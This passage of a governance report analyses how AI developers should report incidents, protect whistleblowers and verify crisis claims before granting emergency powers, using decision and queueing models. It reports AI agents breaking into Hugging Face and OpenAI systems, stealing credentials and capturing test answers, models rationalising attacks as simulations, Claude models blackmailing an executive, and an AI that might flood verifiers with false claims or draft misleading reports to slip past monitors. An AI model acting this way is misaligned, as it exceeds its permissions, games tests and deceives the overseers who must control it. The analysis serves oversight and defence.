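Other notifications in 2026 took much longer. TechRadar reports that OpenAI told Australia about a breach 84 days after it happened, and that Google took about four months to confirm a May breach by its Gemini model. Anthropic found in late September that a model had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the US State Department, one of them in May. Mission Local reports that agents linked to OpenAI hijacked a German website in May, and that the hijacking became public only when Reuters reported it in September.

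Anthropic took 72 days to notice the false murder tip in Philadelphia and another nine to tell the police. Even if the tip had been a reportable incident, New York's 72-hour rule would have applied only to those last nine days. A shorter deadline would not have reduced the first 72 days, which depended on how well Anthropic was searching its own records. Deadlines that start at discovery can reward a company for not looking, so they need to come with a duty to monitor.

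The list of known cases is probably incomplete. A TechRadar article by an executive at a security company counts about 30 accounts of unauthorized agent actions that four developers disclosed between July and October, but his own tally is over 80. He has a commercial interest in the subject, though an incomplete public count is likely when most disclosure is voluntary.

### Employees who see what the notice misses

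SB 53 protects "covered employees", who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They can tell the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a violation of the law. The company may not forbid these disclosures or retaliate for them. If an employee shows in court that a disclosure contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

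An administrator who gave the chief executive unlogged access might not count as a covered employee under California's SB 53. The state's general whistleblower law would still protect the administrator for reporting a legal violation, but much centralization is legal. Late amendments to SB 53 removed protection for contractors, who may run the systems that hold the weights. Since August 2026, the EU's whistleblower directive has protected people who report breaches of the AI Act.

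Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel and give each person who uses it monthly updates. They must share the disclosures with officers and directors at least once a quarter, except any whom the employee accuses. A quarterly report would come too late for an emergency power that lasts three days. A developer should send any disclosure about a suspended check to the independent directors' law firm the same day, and let every employee and contractor use the channel.

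The company can still try to identify who made an anonymous disclosure, particularly if AI agents read its staff's messages. Employees could instead use the state's portal, where Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* invites developers and the public to submit confidential reports of critical safety incidents. Cal OES must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review those from the public.

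### Proposals to report earlier, and what could go wrong

GovAI proposes extending mandatory reporting to near misses and to incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. Serious enough cases would lead to an independent investigation, which the EU's rules do not currently require. Developers would also have to plan repairs, show that they had made them and share the lessons with the industry. To encourage early and frank reports, GovAI suggests testing a safe harbor, which would limit the legal consequences of what a company discloses.

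These changes would have covered the Hugging Face attack and probably OpenAI's June warning. They would cover a false crisis claim by an AI system only if regulators counted it as a near miss. Regulators should do so when leaders suspended a check because of the claim, even if nobody outside the company was harmed, because the next false claim might lead to something worse.

Early reports will often be wrong, and the errors can do harm. A regulator told on the first day that a spy has stolen model weights might warn other agencies, and a correction three days later may not reach everyone who heard the warning. The first report should separate what the company knows (which permissions changed and which systems it paused) from unverified claims generated by an AI system. The company should have to send any correction to everyone who received the original report.

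Frank reports can also become evidence against the company. Hoefer notes that an account of what failed, and when engineers knew, would help a plaintiff or prosecutor as much as anyone trying to prevent the next incident. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* advises putting investigations under lawyers' direction where appropriate, to preserve legal privilege. That may protect the company but could also keep the evidence from outside investigators. SB 53 already exempts false statements about catastrophic risk if they were reasonable and made in good faith. A wider safe harbor should protect honest mistakes about the threat, but not an executive who hid a change of control.

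A report could also leak. California exempts incident reports from its public-records law, but officials can pass them to the legislature, the governor and the federal government. If the report concerns a spy, every additional reader might warn the suspect. The company could leave out the suspect's name and keep sensitive evidence on its own premises for officials to inspect, but it should still have to disclose the powers its leaders have taken.

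Near-miss reports could overwhelm a small office. When Anthropic widened a search of its test records, it flagged millions of transcripts but found no serious incidents beyond the four it already knew about. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026) lists how to sort incident information among the early choices that will shape how California manages AI risk. A regulator could ask for immediate notice only when an agent crosses a control boundary or people suspend a check, and for monthly totals of everything else.

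An AI system might also write a notice that misleads the regulator. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, argue that reinforcement learning gives models an incentive to mislead investigators, that there is no reliable scientific method for preventing this, and that reporting standards do not yet exist. The same concern applies to crisis claims, because a developer might let the AI system that raised the alarm draft the official report, and an overworked regulator might use a similar model to assess it. California's form covers the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether the incident involved internal use. It should also cover who or what first made the claim, which AI systems helped write the report, and which person checked the original records.

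An executive may then present the report as approval by telling staff that the state "knows about" the emergency. The regulator's automatic receipt should state that nobody has yet checked the claim and that it authorizes nothing. The company should have to attach the receipt to any internal message that mentions the report.

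## How much delay and cost the controls impose

Checking a crisis claim delays the emergency power. If the claim is true, the delay may let a thief or a rogue model do more damage. But the check may also stop the company from handing someone dangerous powers because of a false claim. A simple mathematical model can compare these outcomes, although several of its inputs are guesses.

### A model of the decision

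Leaders can grant the requested power at once, check the claim first, or refuse. Containment starts immediately in every case, so the model counts only what the power would add. The values are invented for illustration.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| *p* | Chance that the claim is true | 0.2 or 0.9 |
| *G* | Gain from granting the power at once if the claim is true | 100 |
| *H* | Harm from granting it on a false claim | 200 |
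| *c* | Gain lost per hour of delay | 1 |
| *T* | Hours the check takes | 24 |
| *s* | Share of true claims that the check confirms | 0.9 |
| *b* | Share of false claims that it wrongly confirms | 0.05 |
| *K* | Cost of the check | 1 |

The expected value of each choice is:

- granting at once: *pG* − (1 − *p*)*H*
- checking first: *ps*(*G* − *cT*) − (1 − *p*)*bH* − *K*
- refusing: 0

When leaders check first, the claim is true and passes with probability *ps*, but the delay removes *cT* of the gain. The claim is false and passes with probability (1 − *p*)*b*, and then it does its full harm. The company pays *K* whatever the result. Refusing is the baseline. A real threat may still do damage after a refusal, and *G* is the part of that damage the power would have prevented.

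Suppose the claim has a 20% chance of being true:

- Granting at once is worth 0.2 × 100 − 0.8 × 200 = −140.
- Checking first is worth 0.2 × 0.9 × (100 − 24) − 0.8 × 0.05 × 200 − 1 = 4.7.

Checking is therefore the best choice, and it stays better than refusing as long as it takes less than 50 hours.

If there is a 90% chance that the crisis is real, granting emergency power at once is worth 70 and a 24-hour check is worth about 60. Checking is then better only if it takes less than about 11 hours. With a 24-hour check and these values, leaders should refuse the power if the chance is below about 14%, check if it is between 14% and 85%, and grant the power at once if it is higher. An uncorroborated report from an AI system would rarely justify a starting estimate above 85%.

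The cost of the check itself barely matters. If one unit were $400,000, about what the METR and Redwood investigators used in API credits at OpenAI, *G* would be $40 million, and stopping the theft of a frontier model's weights could easily be worth more than that.

The share of false claims that the check wrongly confirms matters much more. At a 20% chance, a 24-hour check stops being worthwhile once it wrongly confirms about 8% of false claims instead of 5%. A claimant who can forge evidence could push the share well past 8%.

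### What containment changes

In the example of the engineer suspected of stealing weights, pausing transfers slows or stops the loss while the team checks the claim. Suppose the pause cuts *c* from 1 to 0.25. If the claim has a 90% chance of being true, the check can then take 44 hours instead of 11 before it becomes better to grant the power at once. If the chance is 20%, the check can take 200 hours instead of 50 before it becomes better to refuse.

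Containment also leaves less harm for the emergency power to prevent. If containment reduced *G* to 40, even an instant check would have a value of −1.8 at a 20% chance, so leaders should refuse the power and rely on containment.

A pause also sets the company back, even when the claim is false. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that Anthropic paused higher-risk training environments for several weeks after its models broke into real systems, and that OpenAI committed to a two-week pause in reinforcement learning. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that OpenAI also delayed the release of its Astra model. These pauses followed confirmed break-ins and gave the companies time to repair their systems, so a pause on suspicion alone should be much shorter. If each hour of pausing took 0.1 units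 off the value of a check, a 24-hour check would lose another 2.4 units, about half of its value in the 20% example.

Prevention can also be expensive. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a security drive that began in April, before the company discovered these break-ins. Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and its product teams stopped developing most new features.

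### Why people will dispute G and H

Nobody can measure the gain (*G*) or the harm (*H*) directly, and the person asking for the power has a reason to exaggerate *G* and play down *H*. An executive might describe unlogged access to model weights as an investigative tool. A director worried about a takeover might set *H* at 1,000 instead of 200. With that higher value and a 20% chance, the 24-hour check would be worth −27 because even a 5% error rate would be too dangerous, so leaders should refuse the request.

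Adding the external confirmers makes checking worthwhile again. In the earlier example, the verification team and a two-to-one vote together passed 87.5% of real threats and about 0.04% of false ones. If they could do this within the same 24 hours and at the same cost, checking would be worth about 12, assuming their errors are independent.

For a narrow power, such as logged, read-only access to one engineer's files, *H* might be only 10. Granting the power at once and checking the claim first would then each be worth about 12. An executive who asks for a narrower power can therefore justify a faster decision.

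The independent directors should agree on a range for *G* and *H* for each listed power before any alarm. They will probably get some of the numbers wrong, but they won't yet know whose request the numbers will help.

### A time budget for checking

The length of a check should depend on what the decision requires. A developer could plan for three lengths:

| Time allowed | What the check can establish | What it usually leaves open |
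|---|---|---|
| Up to 4 hours | Whether one record from outside the claimant's control matches the claim, and whether an approved transfer or exercise explains it | Who was responsible, and whether someone forged both records |
| Up to 24 hours | Whether a person reading the raw records reaches the same finding, whether the AI system changes its answer when the inputs change, and whether another organisation's records agree | The full extent of the damage, and the motive |
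| One week or more | How the incident happened, which other systems it affected, and whether the evidence is complete | Motives that left no trace |

A four-hour check leaves little spare time. The team might take 30 minutes to assemble and restate the claim, an hour to get the outside record, and another 30 minutes to write private estimates. The external confirmers would then have two hours, and one of those could pass before a deputy replaces a confirmer who does not answer.

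OpenAI and Hugging Face matched their records within about a day of the July 19 alert, but the outside investigation took weeks. Anthropic has likewise given METR eight weeks, with the option of an extension, to investigate Anthropic's own four incidents.

Rushing is especially risky when judging a model's motives. On July 30, Anthropic described its first three incidents as closer to operational failures, because Claude had repeatedly written in its reasoning that the real internet was a simulation. Researchers later reran Claude Mythos 5 from points in the transcript, with clearer evidence that the systems were real. The model mostly kept attacking, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now thinks its models' reasoning was biased towards a conclusion that let them continue. It says it should not have relied so heavily on Claude's own account, and that its wish to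 disclose quickly had limited the early analysis.

Leaders deciding on an emergency power rarely need to know the culprit's motive. The remedy may depend on whether the culprit is a spy or a confused AI agent, but the team can often investigate that after the transfers have stopped.

### How fast real incidents moved

Some of OpenAI's agents moved faster than any of these checks. According to OpenAI, they uploaded a malicious file to Hugging Face at 04:35 UTC on July 11. Three minutes later, one of Hugging Face's servares returned confidential information, and by 05:04 the agents had posted working credentials on their message board. They ran their first command on a Hugging Face server later that day and gained administrative access across several clusters of machines less than 13 hours after that. That was enough time for a four-hour check but not for a day-long one.

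The attack on OpenAI's own systems on July 19 shows what happens when containment is slow:

- At 12:03 UTC, a monitoring tool raised an alert.
- By 14:43, agents had stolen access tokens and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool's own sensors.
- At 15:59, they gained full control of a machine outside their container.
- At 16:48, one of them created an administrator account.
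- At 17:34, an agent captured the answer to its test.
- At 17:37, responders began stopping the tests.

Responders took more than five and a half hours to begin stopping the tests. Stopping a test is a containment action, so they did not need an emergency power to do it.

OpenAI has since changed its procedure. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity, and it pages them at any hour for the most severe alerts. If staff cannot show within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are supposed to pause the activity. Fortune (2026) describes the pause as automatic and reports that Anthropic has built a similar tool.

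Under that procedure, responders on July 19 might have paused the tests by about 13:03, 100 minutes before the secrets were stolen, according to the timeline. But they would have had to know which tests to stop, and they connected the alert to the hacking test only later. OpenAI is now building a tool that finds and halts tests by type across the company.

Finding everything that needs stopping can take days. OpenAI had shut down all known work on the research model's family by July 23, but staff found another version still running and stopped it on July 29. Some of the hourly loss can therefore continue after someone orders a pause.

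Anthropic's incidents lasted between about 10 and 34 hours of active work. The company now has an automated classifier that can block an attempt to escape a test before the action runs. When Anthropic tested its new monitors on the incidents, the ones that block actions in real time reliably caught the behaviour. A separate monitor that reads the model's reasoning afterward missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning led it to classify the targets as simulated. Anthropic also found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings about flawed training environments as false alarms.

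The longest delay at OpenAI came before anyone opened a formal investigation. Axios reports that a month before the June 27 alert, an internal team had seen an agent using the message board and others reaching the internet without permission. A one-day check would have been short by comparison and might have brought those warnings together.

### When claims arrive too quickly

All these times assume that the team can start work immediately. Suppose instead that it can check two claims a day on average, that claims arrive at random, and that some take much longer to check than others. If the team handles them in order, queueing theory gives the average time from a claim's arrival to the team's answer, in days:

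1 / (capacity − arrival rate)

Each check takes half a day on average, so two claims can be checked per day. If one claim arrives a day, an answer takes an average of 1 / (2 − 1) = 1 day. If 1.8 arrive a day, it takes 1 / (2 − 1.8) = 5 days, and about nine claims are waiting or under review at any time. If two or more arrive a day, the backlog keeps growing.

Five days is far longer than 50 hours, the point at which checking stops being worthwhile in the 20% example. A misaligned AI or a dishonest executive could therefore bypass the team without fooling it, by sending it plausible claims until leaders lose patience and act before it answers.

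Good reports can also cause delays if too many arrive. The curl project closed its bug bounty on February 1, 2026, because of invalid AI-written reports. Its maintainer writes in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) that invalid reports are no longer a problem, but that total reports now arrive at about twice the 2025 rate. If the number of claims reaching a verification team also doubled, from 0.9 to 1.8 a day, the team's average time to answer would rise from 22 hours to five days, even if every claim deserved attention.

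Convincing false reports also reduce the team's capacity. According to ITPro, the maintainer said in 2024 that polished reports take longer to research and discard, and that a person has to assess every one. If one claim arrives each day and such reports cut the team's capacity from 2 claims a day to 1.5, a claim would take two days to answer instead of one.

The team can limit its workload by accepting only claims that come with a request for a listed power and leaving the rest to security staff. It can also use the provenance log to merge duplicates, so that five documents based on one line in a network log count as one claim. If an average of 1.8 claims arrive each day and a team can check two a day, adding a reserve team with the same capacity cuts the average time from a claim's arrival to the end of its check from five days to about 15 hours.

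The team should start with the claims where containment has done least to reduce the hourly loss. Ordering claims by their stated deadlines would reward whoever invented the shortest one. If one AI system suddenly sends dozens of claims, staff can pause the system and treat the claims as a single case. They should still check a few promptly, because a real attack could also produce a burst of warnings.

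### Ways to cut the delay

Drills let people find missing phone numbers and unclear responsibilities before a crisis. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports that players in exercises by the research organisation RAND wanted a detailed response plan before the crisis and rapid analysis of AI and cyber threats during it. The exercises take little time. Girven, whose RAND team had run 52 two-hour sessions, counts more than 1,400 player hours in total, or about 27 per session.

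Most of these exercises prepare governments. Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026) ran simulated crises in Germany, the Netherlands and France, with 15 to 20 senior officials in each country playing cabinet members (*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*). An exercise described in IST's *Responding to the Unknown* is closer to the case of a crisis claim, because players received ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at a frontier AI lab.

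A developer's drills should include both staged threats and false claims, so that the company can estimate *T*, *s* and *b*. Reliable estimates need many drills. If the team confirmed none of 20 false claims, its true error rate could still be as high as 16%, twice the rate allowed in the 20% example. The team would need to get through about 45 false claims without confirming any to bring that upper limit below 8%. The company should mark every drill in its log, since test data in a live system caused the false missile alarm of 1979.

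The people involved also have to be reachable on weekends. OpenAI's June 27 and July 19 alerts both came on weekends, as did much of the attack on Hugging Face. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says a serious alert now reaches a responder within minutes on any day. A developer should pay its external confirmers and their deputies to be on call in the same way.

The team should also test its analysis tools in advance. Hugging Face used AI agents to analyze more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. But the commercial models it tried first blocked its requests because their safeguards could not distinguish investigators from attackers, so it switched to an open-weight model on its own machines. Wijk and colleagues were also blocked at OpenAI until the company gave them a model version without its cyber safeguards. OpenAI also raised their processing limit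 from 40 million tokens (word fragments) a minute to 400 million by the third visit. A verification team should have similar access and limits in place before an alarm.

Confirmers can also save time by agreeing on a standard of evidence beforehand. In the model, granting a power after a check is worthwhile only if the chance that the claim is true exceeds *H* / (*G* − *cT* + *H*). With the values above, this threshold is 67% at the start and 72% after 24 hours. In the verification team's earlier example, the single log entry puts the chance at about 67%, which would not be enough after any delay. Adding an independent record raises it to about 97%, which would be enough even after 24 hours. For each kind of claim, the confirmers could list the records they would accept, so that the team knows what to collect first.

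Provisional powers let defenders start sooner. Suppose an investigator could get logged, read-only access for four hours while the check continues. If the benefit of granting it at once is 30 when the claim is true (*G*) and the harm is 5 when it is false (*H*), doing so is worthwhile if the claim has more than a one-in-seven chance of being true. The access should end automatically, and renewing it should require a full check.

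A short sunset reduces *H* only if the harm builds up over time, so it would do little to make unlogged access to the weights safer.

### When hours decide

The delay from these controls would let some real attacks do more damage. Criminals who broke into a company's systems in 2025 took an average of 29 minutes to move on to another machine, and the fastest took 27 seconds, according to the security company CrowdStrike (2026). Salivio (2026) reports in *AI-fuelled cyber attacks hit in minutes, warns CrowdStrike* that data theft began within four minutes of entry in one of the company's cases. CrowdStrike has an incentive to emphasize the speed of such attacks because it sells protection against them, but OpenAI's agents were similarly fast at Hugging Face.

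In attacks like these, the gain from an emergency power may drop suddenly instead of shrinking steadily. Suppose it stays at 100 for an hour, then falls to zero because the thief has finished copying the weights. If the claim has a 90% chance of being true, granting the power immediately is worth 70, while a four-hour check costs money and saves nothing.

Containment may also fail. On July 19, agents at OpenAI used a stolen signing key to create new administrator credentials, so revoking the known credentials would not have locked the agents out. Defenders in that position might need broad access immediately, and the attacker might control the approver's account.

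But giving an executive emergency power would not stop an attack that succeeds in seconds or minutes either, because the damage would be done before the executive read the warning. Only automatic containment can act that fast. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) recommends circuit-breakers set up in advance for accidental losses of control, and escalating containment when an AI system is actively resisting. For example, defenders could disconnect an entire cluster, which would cut off any holder of forged credentials for it without giving anyone new authority.

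Some emergencies develop over hours, and containment cannot slow them enough for a check. An exemption for urgent claims would help in those cases, but the claimant often sets the deadline. Claude Sonnet 3.6 gave the executive it was blackmailing seven minutes, and Claude 3.5 Haiku gave its supplier one second. If stating a deadline were enough to avoid the check, anyone making a false claim would have a strong reason to state one.

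Suppose that 20 of 100 claims are true and two of those cannot wait. If the exemption let through those two and only eight false claims with invented deadlines, the company would gain 200 and lose 1,600. With these values, an exemption avoids a net loss only if at least two of every three claims that use it are true.

A safer exemption would depend on a measurement that the claimant cannot influence. If the network provider's equipment showed that data was still leaving after the company had paused all transfers, one external confirmer could approve a narrow, logged power for an hour while the other confirmers joined. Unlogged access should still wait for the full check, because someone else can record what the defenders do while they fight an intruder.
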